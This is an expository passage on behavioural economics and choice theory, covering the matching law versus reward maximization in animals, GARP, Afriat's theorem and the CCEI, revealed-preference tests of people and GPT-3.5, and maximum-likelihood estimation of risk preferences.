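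When the centre key was removed, the left key's share of pecks on the left and right keys rose from about 51% to 63%. The share moved in that direction in 19 of 20 comparisons between adjacent sessions, and every bird reversed its preference at least once. Luce's choice axiom rules this out, because it requires the ratio between two options' choice shares to stay the same whatever else is available. The logit model also rules it out if utilities stay fixed. An economist with only the record of pecks might conclude that removing the centre key had made the left key more attractive. Prelec and Herrnstein could explain the shift without any change in what the birds liked, because extra pecks keep earning rewards at the same rate on a ratio key but soon stop earning more on an interval key.

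### Thorne's identity

David Thorne took the circularity further. The rate at which a subject gets reinforcers always equals its rate of responding multiplied by the probability that a response pays off, so R = pB for each option. Dividing one option's equation by the other's gives

B1/B2 = (R1/R2) × (p2/p1)

This is true of any data. Strict matching is the special case in which responses on both options are equally likely to be rewarded. In the VR 20 and VR 40 example, p1 is 0.05 and p2 is 0.025, so p2/p1 is 0.5, the same as the bias estimate from the regression.

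Thorne argued that estimates of bias and sensitivity are averaging artefacts that appear when researchers fit models that violate or conceal such identities. The abstract is in Behaviorist Book Club's *The identities hidden in the matching laws, and their uses* (2010). On this view, a slope of 0.8 comes from forcing a straight line onto the changing ratio p2/p1, and researchers should not expect it to measure an animal's sensitivity.

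Rachlin and Locey (2010), in *Rate, Probability and Matching*, said Thorne had done a valuable service by pointing out other ways to express matching, but objected that some identities hide empirical relationships. One of their three examples was the step from equal probabilities to matching rates. They also questioned his treatment of the time between responses as a function of the schedule, and the apparent simplicity of equations written in probabilities. Thorne (2010), in *Identities and Their Uses*, replied that part of the disagreement came from the two sides' different starting assumptions and that most of the rest was about terminology. He maintained that the identity was general and had already revealed previously unnoticed order.

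The identity can't settle whether matching is a discovery, because it holds for animals that match and for animals that don't. That depends on who determines the two probabilities. On ratio schedules the experimenter does, and there Thorne's word "artefact" seems right for the bias. On two interval schedules, the subject can make p1 and p2 differ widely by splitting its responses evenly when the payoffs are uneven. Herrnstein's pigeons could have done this, but they kept p1 and p2 nearly equal.

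### Whether a subject that matches is maximizing

Even when the subject produces the match, it may do so by melioration, shifting its responses towards whichever option currently yields more food per response (or per minute spent there) until the yields are equal. Strict matching requires these equal average returns. To maximize total food, the subject has to equalize marginal returns, meaning the extra food that one more response on each option would bring. A match therefore doesn't show that the subject is getting as much food as it can, and evidence of that would at least identify what it wants.

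Prelec illustrated the difference with a game. On every trial, a player chooses A or B. Choosing A always has a 3% chance of a reward. Each trial also has a 2% chance of setting up a reward for B, which then stays available until the player next chooses B. The best plan is to choose A twelve times, then B once, and repeat, which earns 4.55 rewards per 100 trials. A player who always chooses the option more likely to give a reward on the next trial will alternate between A and B, which earns 3.48.

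A player who matches earns 3.00, because matching requires both options to return 3% per choice. Choosing B at random on about two trials in three achieves this. A meliorating player ends up there because B looks better than A whenever the player has neglected it, until overuse brings its return down to 3%. The player could have earned the same 3.00 by never choosing B. Prelec compared the problem to choosing lunch at a restaurant with a dependable dish and an exotic one that is best enjoyed rarely. Someone who meliorates keeps ordering the exotic dish until it is no better than the ordinary one.

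On two variable-interval (VI) schedules, matching and maximizing predict nearly the same behaviour. Rachlin and colleagues proposed in 1976 that animals match because they behave as if they maximize their overall rate of reinforcement. Heyman and Luce replied in 1979 that matching does not follow logically from maximizing. They modelled an animal that alternates between the keys, and they expressed its typical reluctance to switch in seconds. If that value is 5 seconds and the schedules are VI 30 seconds and VI 240 seconds, their feedback function implies that a maximizer's response ratio would be about 6% below strict matching. Heyman and Luce were right about the logic, but no experiment with a few pigeons would detect a gap that small. *The active time model of concurrent choice* (2024) still treats matching on two VI schedules as the allocation that maximizes reinforcement.

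An animal gains little extra food by matching exactly. On Herrnstein's schedules of 1.8 and 9 minutes, a bird that made 100 pecks a minute with n at 10 would earn about 37.5 portions of food an hour by matching, and 36.5 by ignoring the difference between the keys and splitting its pecks evenly. So finding a pigeon near the best allocation is weak evidence that it got there by seeking more food.

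### Sixty reinforcers an hour

Matching and maximizing predict different behaviour when one key is on an interval schedule and the other on a ratio schedule. On the VI 1-minute and VR 50 keys from the table, a bird that matches makes 40 of its 100 pecks a minute on the interval key and earns 120 portions an hour. A bird that maximizes would peck the interval key just often enough to collect most of the food there. The marginal returns on the two keys are equal when B = (√(nC) − n)/V, or about 12 pecks a minute on the interval key, which would earn the bird about 138 portions an hour.

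Herrnstein and Heyman ran this kind of test on four pigeons. According to the abstract in Behaviorist Book Club's *Is matching compatible with reinforcement maximization on concurrent variable interval variable ratio?*, the birds approximately matched. Given how fast the birds pecked on each key and how often they switched, Herrnstein and Heyman calculated that the birds earned about 60 fewer reinforcers an hour than they would have by maximizing.

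Ziriax and Silberberg's criticism does not explain away the loss, because the birds could have spent more time on the ratio key and would have eaten more. The loss is harder to interpret. Herrnstein and Heyman found that the birds leaned towards the interval key in time spent but towards the ratio key in number of pecks, because they pecked faster on the ratio key. Fast pecking takes effort, so a bird that wanted both food and rest might reasonably spend time at the key where it could peck slowly and still get food.

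Two defenses of maximizing, one by Rachlin and Burkhard and the other by Staddon, proposed that animals maximize a value that includes time spent resting as well as food. Prelec (1983) objected that such theories contain functions that act as free parameters, so a test has to use situations in which those functions cancel out. He granted that a matching theory could use equally elaborate values. In a 1986 follow-up, Heyman and Herrnstein tried to equalize effort by using food that arrived without any required peck as the alternative to a ratio schedule. The results still fit matching, according to the summary in Behaviorist Book Club's *More on concurrent interval-ratio schedules*. That makes effort a less likely explanation of the loss, though it can't rule out everything else a pigeon might value.

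Prelec also showed why a good matching fit can't decide the issue. If both options follow his formula, a subject that maximizes total food satisfies

B1/B2 = √(n1/n2) × (R1/R2)

This is the generalized matching law with a slope of 1 and a bias that depends only on the schedules and the pattern of visits. On the VI 1-minute and VR 50 keys, the bias is √(10/50), or 0.45, in favour of the ratio key. An analyst who found that number might report that the bird strongly prefers the ratio key, even though the bird is indifferent between the keys and is only maximizing its food. When n is the same for both options, the square root equals 1 and maximizing becomes strict matching.

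Prelec concluded from the experiments available in 1982 that animals respond to average returns and seem insensitive to marginal ones. In 1988, Rachlin, Green and Tormey varied the delay to food on VI-VR schedules. According to Behaviorist Book Club's summary, neither pure matching nor pure maximizing fitted the pigeons' choices. A mixed account fitted better when it allowed for the lower value of delayed food and for how the birds perceived the alternatives. Food on an interval key may be late as well as infrequent, and a bird that discounts late food is not maximizing the number of portions in a session.

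### Why an animal might match anyway

Sakai and Fukai's *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?* (2008) offers a way to connect the two rules. They proved that partial maximization of reward leads to matching, whatever algorithm carries it out. To see what "partial" can mean, let s be the share of choices that go to option 1, and let r1 and r2 be the average rewards per choice. The average reward overall is W = s·r1 + (1 − s)·r2. If r1 and r2 themselves change with s, then

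dW/ds = (r1 − r2) + s·(dr1/ds) + (1 − s)·(dr2/ds)

A full maximizer adjusts s until the whole expression is zero. A subject that ignores the last two terms, which describe how its own habits change the payoffs, stops when r1 equals r2, which is matching. On a pair of ratio schedules, those two terms are zero because the return per response never changes, so ignoring them loses no food. On an interval schedule paired with a ratio schedule, they account for the food the subject loses by matching.

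Sakai and Fukai also warn against confusing the matching law with probability matching, in which a subject chooses each option in proportion to its reward per choice. On VR 20 and VR 40, a probability matcher would make two thirds of its responses on VR 20 but get four fifths of its food there, which violates the matching law. It would also earn less than a subject that always chose VR 20.

Kubanek and Snyder (2015), in *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff Between Reward Maximization and Demands on Neural Computation*, studied monkeys in a task where overmatching would have earned more reward. The monkeys matched almost exactly. If reward alone had shaped their choices, they should have chosen the richer option more often, so the result is evidence against treating matching as a sign of perfect reward maximization. Kubanek and Snyder propose that matching is a compromise between collecting reward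 and keeping the computation simple.

Kubanek (2024), in *Matching provides efficient decisions*, simulated matching across a broad range of decision problems. Matching achieved a high or near-optimal gain after evaluating the options only once, which would make it a sensible rule for an animal with limited time and brainpower. The simulations don't establish that animals use matching for this reason. The result still complicates inferring preferences, because a monkey that leaves reward uncollected may want the reward as much as a maximizer does and be using a less demanding method to get it.

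### Checks an analyst can run

The easiest check is to simulate the experiment with a subject that ignores payoffs. The analyst programs the same schedules, including the changeover delay and the rule for ending sessions. The simulated subject should have the real subject's response rates and typical visit lengths, because those affect n. The analyst runs it through all the conditions many times, fits the usual line to each set of results, and counts how often the simulated slope comes as close to 1 as the real one did.

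At least two kinds of simulated subject are worth including, one with a fixed preference, such as 70:30, and one whose preference drifts at random between conditions. On VR 20 and VR 40, the fixed subject's points cluster in one place, so they can't determine a slope, while the drifting subject produces a slope of about 1, which looks like matching. On five pairs of VI schedules, the fixed subject produces a slope near 0 and a bias of about 2.3. If a real animal has a slope of 0.8 on those schedules, its choices clearly depend on the payoffs in some way.

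Another check is to change the feedback function while keeping the obtained reinforcers as similar as possible. *Inter-response-time reinforcement and relative reinforcer frequency control choice* (Tanno and Silberberg, 2014) did this with eight rats. In one part of each session, the rats chose between VR 20 and VI 90 seconds. In the other part, the experimenters replaced the ratio schedule with an interval schedule adjusted to deliver reinforcers at about the same rate. Extra presses raised the reinforcement rate much more on the ratio lever, so a rat that attended to marginal returns should have spent more of its time there.

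The rats divided their time almost identically in the two parts, though they pressed faster on the ratio lever. This fits the view that relative payoffs govern where an animal spends its time and a separate process governs how fast it responds. But the ratio lever and its replacement each supplied about 97% of the food, which left little room for a difference and weakens the evidence. In a further condition, after completing the ratio, a rat also had to leave more than 0.8 seconds between two presses to get its food. The lever's share of the food fell to about 30%, and the time allocations still agreed.

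Experimenters can also remove most of the feedback in advance. Under dependent scheduling, the program assigns the next reinforcer to one option and sets up no others until the subject has collected it. A subject that neglects the poorer key therefore stops earning on the richer one too, so the obtained ratio stays at the programmed ratio however the subject divides its responses. In Taylor and colleagues' study, the therapist changed sides of the room on a timetable, which had a similar effect because the child's movements could not alter where the therapist stood.

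Finally, the analyst can compare how well models of matching, maximizing and fixed preference explain the same choices, with the feedback function included in each. The comparison should start from the programmed schedules, because the obtained reinforcers depend partly on the choices the models are meant to predict. It also needs a separate estimate of n, such as one based on the record of when the animal switched keys. On the VI 1-minute and VR 50 keys, a maximizer with n at 10 and a matcher with n at 38 both make about 12 pecks a minute on the interval key, so both models will fit if the analyst leaves n free to vary.

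## Testing whether choices fit any stable preference at all

Models of matching, maximizing and fixed preference each use a specific formula, so a poor fit may only mean that the analyst picked the wrong one. Economists can instead test, without choosing a formula, whether any stable ranking of the options could have produced the choices.

The test applies Samuelson's rule to choices from several budgets, each with its own prices and amount to spend. Preferences revealed directly by single purchases can form chains. An agent that buys A when it could have bought B, and later buys B when it could have bought C, indirectly reveals a preference for A over C, even if it never had to choose between those two.

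The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out contradictory chains of revealed preferences. Let x_t be the bundle bought on occasion t and p_t the prices then, so another bundle x_s would have cost p_t·x_s. The agent directly reveals a preference for x_t over x_s when p_t·x_s ≤ p_t·x_t. If a chain of such preferences leads from x_t to x_s, GARP requires that p_s·x_t ≥ p_s·x_s, meaning that x_t was not strictly cheaper than x_s when the agent bought x_s. The costs can be equal because an agent may be indifferent between two bundles and buy either.

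Suppose an agent has 10 to spend on two goods:

| Prices of goods 1 and 2 | Bundle bought | Its cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
| (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 10 | 8 |

The first purchase reveals a preference for (2, 4) over (4, 2), and the second reveals the opposite. Each time, the agent could have bought the other bundle and had 2 left to buy more. The choices form a cycle and violate GARP, so no stable preference for having more of these goods can explain them.

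The agent in this example bought more of whichever good cost more. Someone who takes a high price as a sign of quality might do that on purpose. A violation therefore shows that the agent's choices don't come from a fixed ranking of the quantities the researcher recorded, not that the agent is confused.

### What Afriat's theorem guarantees

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices satisfying GARP always fit some utility function. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, gives the theorem as an equivalence between three statements. The choices satisfy GARP. There are numbers u_t and λ_t, with every λ_t positive, such that for every pair of occasions

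u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t)

And some continuous, increasing and concave utility function has its maximum, on every budget, at the bundle the agent bought.

The number u_t is the utility assigned to a bundle, and λ_t is the value of an extra unit of money on that occasion. The inequalities are linear, so a computer can find suitable numbers or establish that none exist. With those numbers, an analyst can write down a utility function that fits all the choices:

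U(x) = min over t of [u_t + λ_t p_t·(x − x_t)]

The theorem does not show that the agent's own preferences have this shape. Concavity implies that the agent likes a mixture of two equally good bundles at least as much as either one. But if any utility function fits the choices, and under it every bundle has a slightly better one close by, then a concave function fits them too. The concavity comes from the construction, and choices from ordinary budgets could not have contradicted it.

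### Scoring a violation

One small inconsistency is enough to violate GARP, so researchers usually also report a score, the Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI). They shrink every budget by a factor e and count x_t as preferred to x_s only if p_t·x_s ≤ e(p_t·x_t). The index is the highest e at which the choices satisfy GARP.

In the example, setting e to 0.9 reduces each budget to 9. The rejected bundle in each choice still costs 8, so the cycle remains. At 0.8 each budget is 8, and neither rejected bundle costs strictly less than the budget, so the index is 0.8.

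Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects to saying that this agent wasted 20% of its income, as many papers would. He argues that waste requires some measure of welfare that the agent could have achieved for less. That measure can't be the agent's utility, because no utility function fits its choices. He also considers how much the agent would save by buying each bundle at the other's prices. In the example above it would save 4 out of 20, which happens to be 20%, but he constructs another pair of choices, also with an index of 0.8, where the saving is 35%. In that pair, one rejected bundle cost 80% of the budget and the other cost 50%. Breaking either link ends the cycle, so the index depends only on the link that breaks first as the budgets shrink.

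Echenique prefers a more exact interpretation, which he credits to Polisson and Quah. With an index of 0.8, there is a utility function under which the agent could never have reached the utility of its chosen bundle for less than 80% of what it spent. For the worked example, one such function is

U = min(x1 + 2x2, 2x1 + x2)

Both bundles have a utility of 8 under this function, and at either set of prices the cheapest way to reach that utility costs 8. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) explains how shrunken budgets and this kind of cost efficiency are related in general.

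The index is also a poor measure of how often an agent is inconsistent. Echenique imagines Alice, who follows one preference in nine periods out of ten and a very different one in the tenth, and Bob, who alternates between the same two preferences. Both score 0.8, even though Alice's choices become consistent if one is removed and Bob's only if five are. Following Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2018), Echenique separates the calculation into two steps, finding an efficiency for each choice and then combining them. The CCEI uses only the lowest efficiency, so Alice's nine consistent choices don't raise her score.

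### How often random choices would pass

An agent may pass the test only because the budgets left little opportunity to fail. If one budget line lies entirely inside another, no pair of purchases can produce a contradiction. Researchers still use a benchmark that Bronars (1987) proposed in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*. They simulate agents that pick a random point on each budget line and calculate the share that violate GARP. A higher share means a more powerful test.

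By this standard, the two budgets in the worked example are a weak test. To violate GARP, the agent has to choose from the part of each budget line that lies inside the other budget. That part is one third of each line, so a random agent fails with probability 1/9 and passes about 89% of the time. If the agent had 19 instead of 10 to spend at prices (2, 1), the lines would cross close to a corner, and a random agent would fail less than 2% of the time. A violation would still be informative on either pair, because an agent that follows a stable preference without error never commits one.

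Adding budgets makes the test much more demanding. *Giving According to GARP* (Andreoni and Miller, 2002) found that 78.1% of simulated random agents violated the axiom on eight budgets and 94.7% on eleven. Household spending records can provide a much weaker test, even when they cover many years. *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) cites earlier work that attributes this to incomes growing over time while relative prices stay fairly stable.

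A lenient threshold reduces the test's power to detect random choices. When Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh reanalysed the 2002 experiment, 75% of random agents violated GARP, but only 59% had an index below 0.95 and 46% below 0.90. A researcher who treats an index of 0.90 or higher as close enough to rational would accept more than half of the random agents.

Random agents may also be the wrong comparison, since real subjects could cluster where the budget lines don't cross. The usual alternative is to create artificial subjects by drawing each choice from those that real subjects made on the same budget. Andreoni and colleagues give an example with two subjects and two budgets where about 12% of random agents would violate GARP. Recombining the two subjects' choices produces violations in 25% of the artificial subjects or in none, depending on where those choices fall.

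In *Are consumers rational?*, Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) reverse the burden of proof by taking random behaviour as the null hypothesis. They conclude that a consumer is approximately maximizing utility only if they can reject that hypothesis. This seems the better default for anyone who plans to treat a pass as evidence of a preference, because budgets that provide only a weak test then lead to no conclusion instead of a favourable one.

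### What a consistent record leaves open

Suppose the agent had bought (4, 3) at prices (1, 2) and (3, 4) at prices (2, 1). Each bundle cost 10 on the day the agent bought it and would have cost 11 on the other day. These choices satisfy GARP, but they don't reveal which of the two bundles the agent prefers. Two utility functions that explain both purchases are

U = min(x1 + 2x2, 2x1 + x2 + 0.5)

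V = min(x1 + 2x2 + 0.5, 2x1 + x2)

Under U, the bundle (3, 4) scores 10.5 and (4, 3) scores 10, but V ranks (4, 3) higher. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) explains that choices reveal a preference between two purchased bundles only when every such function that fits the data ranks them the same way.

One more purchase may settle the ranking. If goods 1 and 2 both cost 1 and the agent has 7 to spend, it can afford either bundle, and buying (4, 3) would reveal that it likes (4, 3) at least as much as the other. But if it bought 3.5 of each good, that would only reveal that it likes this new bundle at least as much as each of the other two, leaving those two unranked relative to each other.

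The choices do put limits on the agent's indifference curves, which join bundles it likes equally. Varian worked out the methods for finding these limits in 1982. For example, a bundle with 8 units of good 1 must have between 1 and 3 units of good 2 to be exactly as good as (4, 3). The lower limit is 1 because the agent bought (4, 3) at prices (1, 2) when it could have bought (8, 1) for the same 10. The upper limit is 3 because (8, 3) has more of good 1 than (4, 3) and no less of good 2. If the agent also buys (8, 2) for 16 at prices (1, 4), when (4, 3) would have cost the same, the upper limit falls to 2.

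The choices justify only a range from 1 to 2. An analyst who reports a single number, such as 1.6, gets the extra precision from assuming a particular formula.

### People sharing money and taking risks

Andreoni and Miller used GARP to test whether generosity follows a stable preference. They gave 176 economics students tokens to divide between themselves and an anonymous person. A token could be worth more to one person than to the other, so the price of giving the other person a dollar ranged from 25 cents to $4. Each student made a choice for each of eight or eleven budgets, and the experimenters paid out one of those choices at random.

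Eighteen students violated GARP, far fewer than if they had chosen at random. Of these, 14 still had an index of 1, because an arbitrarily small change to their choices would have removed the violation, and three scored below 0.95. Forty students kept everything, 25 always equalized the payoffs, and 11 gave the tokens to whoever would get more from them. All three policies satisfy GARP, so satisfying it doesn't show whether a preference is selfish or kind.

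One group also answered questions in which they could reduce the other person's payoff only by reducing their own. About 23% had preferences that did not increase in both payoffs, which Andreoni and Miller interpret as jealousy or spite. Afriat's theorem guarantees that an increasing utility function fits the choices of anyone who passes GARP on ordinary budgets, but for these students that function would have wrongly predicted choices on the additional questions.

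In *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty*, Choi, Fisman and colleagues (2007) showed subjects budget lines on a computer screen and had them divide their wealth between two risky assets. The graphical interface made it easy to collect many choices from each subject, so the researchers could test consistency and estimate a two-parameter utility function for each one. The subjects' behaviour varied widely.

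In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) applied the method to a Dutch household panel. Each participant made 25 choices between a blue account and a red account, on budget lines that a computer drew at random. According to slides by Silverman (2015), one of the researchers, the 1,182 participants had an average CCEI of 0.881 and a median of 0.930. A quarter scored 0.998 or more, and a tenth scored 0.676 or less. People who scored one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth.

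That association suggests that the score captures something practically important, though not necessarily good judgement in every choice. For example, suppose both accounts are equally likely to pay, and someone always puts everything in the blue one. Her choices satisfy GARP perfectly because they fit a preference for blue money alone. But on every budget where the red account offers more, she gives up a larger prize with the same chance of winning.

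### Rats with budgets

Experimenters can give a rat a budget by allowing it a fixed number of lever presses as income and setting a price in presses for each commodity. In *Experimental Studies of Consumer Demand Behavior Using Laboratory Animals*, Kagel, Battalio and colleagues (1975) found that animals bought more of a commodity when its price fell and less when its price rose. *Demand curves for animal consumers* (Kagel, Battalio and colleagues) reported that this also held when the experimenters adjusted income to compensate for the price change.

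The compensation connects these experiments to GARP. Suppose two drinks each cost 10 presses a portion, and a rat with 200 presses buys 12 portions of drink A and 8 of drink B. The experimenter raises the price of A to 20 presses and cuts B to 5. The old bundle now costs 280 presses, so the experimenter raises the rat's income to 280. If the rat then bought 13 portions of A and 4 of B, it would violate GARP. It would be choosing that bundle over the old one, which it could still buy, after making the opposite choice at the old prices, when the new bundle would have cost only 170 of its 200 presses. A consistent rat that spends its whole income therefore can't respond to the compensated price rise by buying more of A.

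The direction of the change in demand is a fairly undemanding test on its own. A rat that picked a random point on each budget line would buy 10 portions of A on average before the price change and 7 after it, so its average demand would also slope down. Gary Becker made this point about random consumers in 1962. Checking each animal's full set of choices against GARP gives stronger evidence, provided enough of the budgets cross to detect an animal that chooses at random.

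A demand curve can also hide limits in the rats' behaviour. Kagel and colleagues found that large changes in the relative prices of essential commodities severely disrupted consumption. Compensation can cause a further problem because it changes how many choices the rat can make. Van Wingerden, Marx and Kalenscher (2015), in *Budget Constraints Affect Male Rats' Choices between Differently Priced Commodities*, point out that earlier studies had measured demand only over all the choices from a budget, so they couldn't tell whether compensation altered the rats' sequence of choices or only made it longer.

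Counting a rat's choices and counting its presses can lead to opposite conclusions about what it prefers. *A Review of Behavioral Economic Manipulations Affecting Drug versus Nondrug Choice* describes rats that chose alcohol over social contact about 80% of the time when each required one press. When alcohol required 24 presses, they chose the two about equally often, and the experimenters inferred that the rats' preference for alcohol had weakened. But about 95% of the rats' presses were now for alcohol. The revealed-preference approach doesn't require picking one measure, because it uses both how much of each option the rats chose and how many presses each required. The rats chose relatively less alcohol when it required more presses, which a stable preference could easily produce.

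### Getting matching out of utility maximization

Rachlin, Green and colleagues argued in *Economic demand theory and psychological studies of choice* that psychologists could study choice with demand theory, and that its most useful concept was substitutability, or how readily one good can replace another. Their approach leads to something very like the matching law.

Suppose each option is on an interval schedule where extra responses bring less and less, so that R_i = c_i B_i^m with m between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the animal's utility is R1^s + R2^s, where s is 1 if the two reinforcers are perfect substitutes and lower if they are not. One more response on option i then adds ms·R_i^s/B_i to utility. An animal with a fixed number of responses to spend does best when this amount is the same for both options, which gives

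B1/B2 = (R1/R2)^s

This is the generalized matching law with no bias and sensitivity equal to s. If both keys deliver the same grain, s is 1 and an animal that maximizes utility matches exactly. If the goods are complements, like food and water, s is negative (the utility formula needs a change of sign), and the animal works harder for whichever is scarcer. Kagel and colleagues found that essential commodities behaved as complements.

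The derivation depends on the feedback function. With R_i = c_i B_i^m, the extra return from one more response is always m times the average return, so equalizing the extra returns across alternatives also equalizes the average returns. Prelec's hyperbolic function lacks this property, which is why it produced the extra square-root term. The usual slope of 0.8 is also hard to explain on this account, since identical grain from two alternatives should be perfectly substitutable.

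Other utility functions also lead to matching. *Rethinking the Choice Behavior of Sugar Metabolism in Bacteria* treats a cell as a consumer that divides a fixed budget for making enzymes among several sugars. If u_i is the share of the budget for sugar i and r_i is the return on it, the cell maximizes the sum of r_i ln u_i by setting u_i = r_i/Σr_k, which is strict matching. But the weights in this function are the returns, so the function changes whenever the payoffs change. It therefore doesn't represent a stable preference, even if the cell maximizes it in every condition.

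### Language models

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran the budget test on GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In each run, the model divided 25 budgets of 100 points each between two goods. In separate sets of runs, the goods were payoffs from two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for itself and for someone else, or meat and tomatoes. They also gave the same tasks to a representative sample of Americans.

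| Goods | GPT-3.5, average CCEI | Runs with no violation, out of 100 | People, average CCEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.998 | 95 | 0.980 |
| Money now or later | 0.997 | 89 | 0.985 |
| Money for self or other | 0.997 | 81 | 0.967 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.999 | 92 | 0.963 |

The test could detect random choice, since 99.9% of simulated random agents violated GARP on the same budgets. GPT-3.5's answers therefore followed a stable pattern, but they became much less consistent when the researchers stated the same prices in a different form or offered a list of options.

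It is less clear whether the pattern reflects anything about meat or money. Chen and colleagues also fitted a utility function with a weight α on one good and a curvature ρ. Across all four kinds of goods, the model's α was between 0.50 and 0.51 and its ρ between 0.47 and 0.52. The human estimates varied much more, with α between 0.51 and 0.74 on the first reading of the labels.

The order, people first and GPT-3.5 second, is stated only for the first pair of figures, but it fits the other pairs too. The human ρ ranged from 0.33 to 0.98.

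When α and ρ are both 0.5, the agent spends its points in proportion to the two exchange rates. If a point buys 3 units of one good or 2 of the other, it puts 60 points on the first and 40 on the second. A few lines of code could follow this rule without any information about what the goods were. The code would satisfy GARP on every budget, and its fitted parameters would be very close to GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5 may not have used this rule, but its near-perfect score doesn't rule it out.

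*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) later repeated the risk and sharing tasks with four models, again with 25 budgets per run. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treated the scores a model gives to each label on a menu as its utilities and checked them for transitivity, monotonicity and four other properties. The models were more coherent about the economic content of the options than about irrelevant features. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that results in this field depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the kind of choice.

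Most of this evidence also comes from a fairly simple version of the test. With only two goods, any longer cycle of preferences implies a contradiction between two bundles, so Chen and colleagues' budgets could not reveal an agent whose choices are consistent between every pair of bundles but form a cycle over three. Andrews suggests that tests with more goods and more budgets would be more demanding, and they are cheap to run on a language model.

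Andrews also proposes using the test in training, by penalizing a model in proportion to 1 − CCEI. This would make the model's choices more consistent without specifying which preferences it should have, and he stresses that a perfectly consistent model could still have a terrible utility function. A high score would then be harder to interpret, because the developer would have trained the model to produce it.

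Deciding which answers belong to the same agent is also difficult. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which giving a model specialist roles, such as economist or biotechnology expert, substantially reduced its compliance with GARP. He recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within each batch. A model could then pass the test in every role even if its choices as an economist contradicted those it made as a biotechnology expert.

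## Estimating utility parameters from noisy choices

GARP can narrow down where an agent's indifference curves lie, but it rarely gives a single value for a parameter such as risk aversion. To get one, analysts assume a formula for utility and another for the noise in the choices. They then find the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood.

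### A fit to sixty choices

Suppose a woman chooses repeatedly between a sure payment and a gamble with a half chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. She faces each of three sure payments 20 times:

| Sure payment | Times she took the gamble, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| $16 | 15 |
| $25 | 10 |
| $36 | 5 |

The analyst assumes that x dollars have a utility of x^r. If r is below 1, each extra dollar adds less than the one before, which makes her averse to risk. With a sure payment of s, the logit model gives

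P(gamble) = 1/(1 + exp(−σ(0.5 × 100^r − s^r)))

Any pair of values for r and σ gives a probability for each of the 60 choices. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole record is the product of these, and its logarithm is

log L = Σ [n_s ln P_s + (20 − n_s) ln(1 − P_s)]

where n_s is the number of times she took the gamble against s. A computer searches for the r and σ that make this sum as large as possible. Here they are 0.5 and 1.1, which reproduce the three frequencies exactly and give a log L of −36.4. If the analyst insists that utility is linear (r = 1), the best σ gives only −41.1. The choices are therefore more than 100 times as probable under square-root utility.

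The approximate 95% confidence intervals are 0.43 to 0.57 for r and 0.27 to 1.93 for σ, so these choices measure the curvature much more precisely than the noise. Both intervals assume that the formula is right and that her choices are independent. If she remembered her earlier answers and repeated them, the 60 choices would contain less information than 60 independent ones.

An estimate this precise requires some noise in her choices. If she had always taken the gamble against $16 and never against $25 or $36, the likelihood would keep rising as σ grew, so σ would have no finite estimate. We could conclude only that r lies between 0.38 and 0.50.

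### Utility gaps and noise

The logit model can't separate the scale of utility from the noise in a person's choices. Suppose the model multiplies the utility gap between two options by a sensitivity parameter σ, which is higher when choices are less noisy. Someone who chooses soup over a sandwich 88% of the time might then have a utility gap of 2 and a σ of 1, or a gap of 1 and a σ of 2.

Adding money to the sandwich helps. Suppose a dollar is worth 0.5 units of utility to each person. With $2 added, the person with the larger gap still chooses the soup 73% of the time, while the other is indifferent. The first person becomes indifferent at $4. We can observe these indifference points without knowing how much utility a dollar provides, so it is usually safer to report the gap in dollars than in utility.

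An experimenter can also vary the noise, for instance by changing how long people have to decide. In the model that Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2021), in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*, analyse, the log odds of choosing a over b with t seconds to decide are

ln(P(a)/P(b)) = (u(a) − u(b))/λ(t) + α(a) − α(b)

The noise λ(t) shrinks as the time to think increases, and α is an initial bias that determines choices when there is no time to think. They illustrate this with someone choosing between QR codes that pay one euro for each black square. At first, only prior information and how eye-catching each code is influence her choice. With unlimited time she always picks the code that pays most, so her choices reveal her ranking but not how strongly she prefers one code to another.

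Ignoring the bias α can distort the estimated utility gap. If the soup eater picks soup 60% of the time with no time to think and 88% with ten seconds, the log odds rise from 0.4 to 2. The initial 0.4 is bias and only the remaining 1.6 comes from utility, so an analyst who left out α would overstate the gap by a quarter.

### Curvature and probability weights

The woman in the gambling example was indifferent between $25 and a 50% chance of $100. Square-root utility, where each extra dollar adds less than the one before, explains this because √25 = 0.5 × √100. Linear utility explains it equally well if she is pessimistic about chances and gives a 50% chance a weight of only 0.25, because 0.25 × 100 = 25.

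Changing the prize does not separate square-root utility from linear utility with weighted probabilities. For a half chance of $400, both predict indifference at $100 if the linear model gives that chance a weight of 0.25. Changing the probability helps only if the analyst restricts the weights. An 80% chance of $100 is worth $64 under square-root utility, but also under linear utility with a weight of 0.64 on that chance.

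Gambles with two prizes can distinguish square-root utility from linear utility with probability weighting. Suppose a gamble gives equal chances of $100 and $36. Under square-root utility it is worth $64, because the average utility is 8. Under linear utility, with a weight of 0.25 on the larger prize and 0.75 on the smaller one, it is worth $52. Someone offered $58 for certain should therefore choose the gamble under the first model and the $58 under the second.

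A longer procedure measures curvature without knowing the weights. The experimenter finds the x that makes a half chance of x dollars (otherwise nothing) as good as a half chance of $100 (otherwise $9). The experimenter then replaces the $100 with that x and finds a new x. Square-root utility gives $169 and then $256, so the steps grow from $69 to $87. Linear utility with the 0.25 weight gives $127 and then $154, two steps of $27. A different weight would change the size of the linear steps but keep them equal.

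### Discount curves

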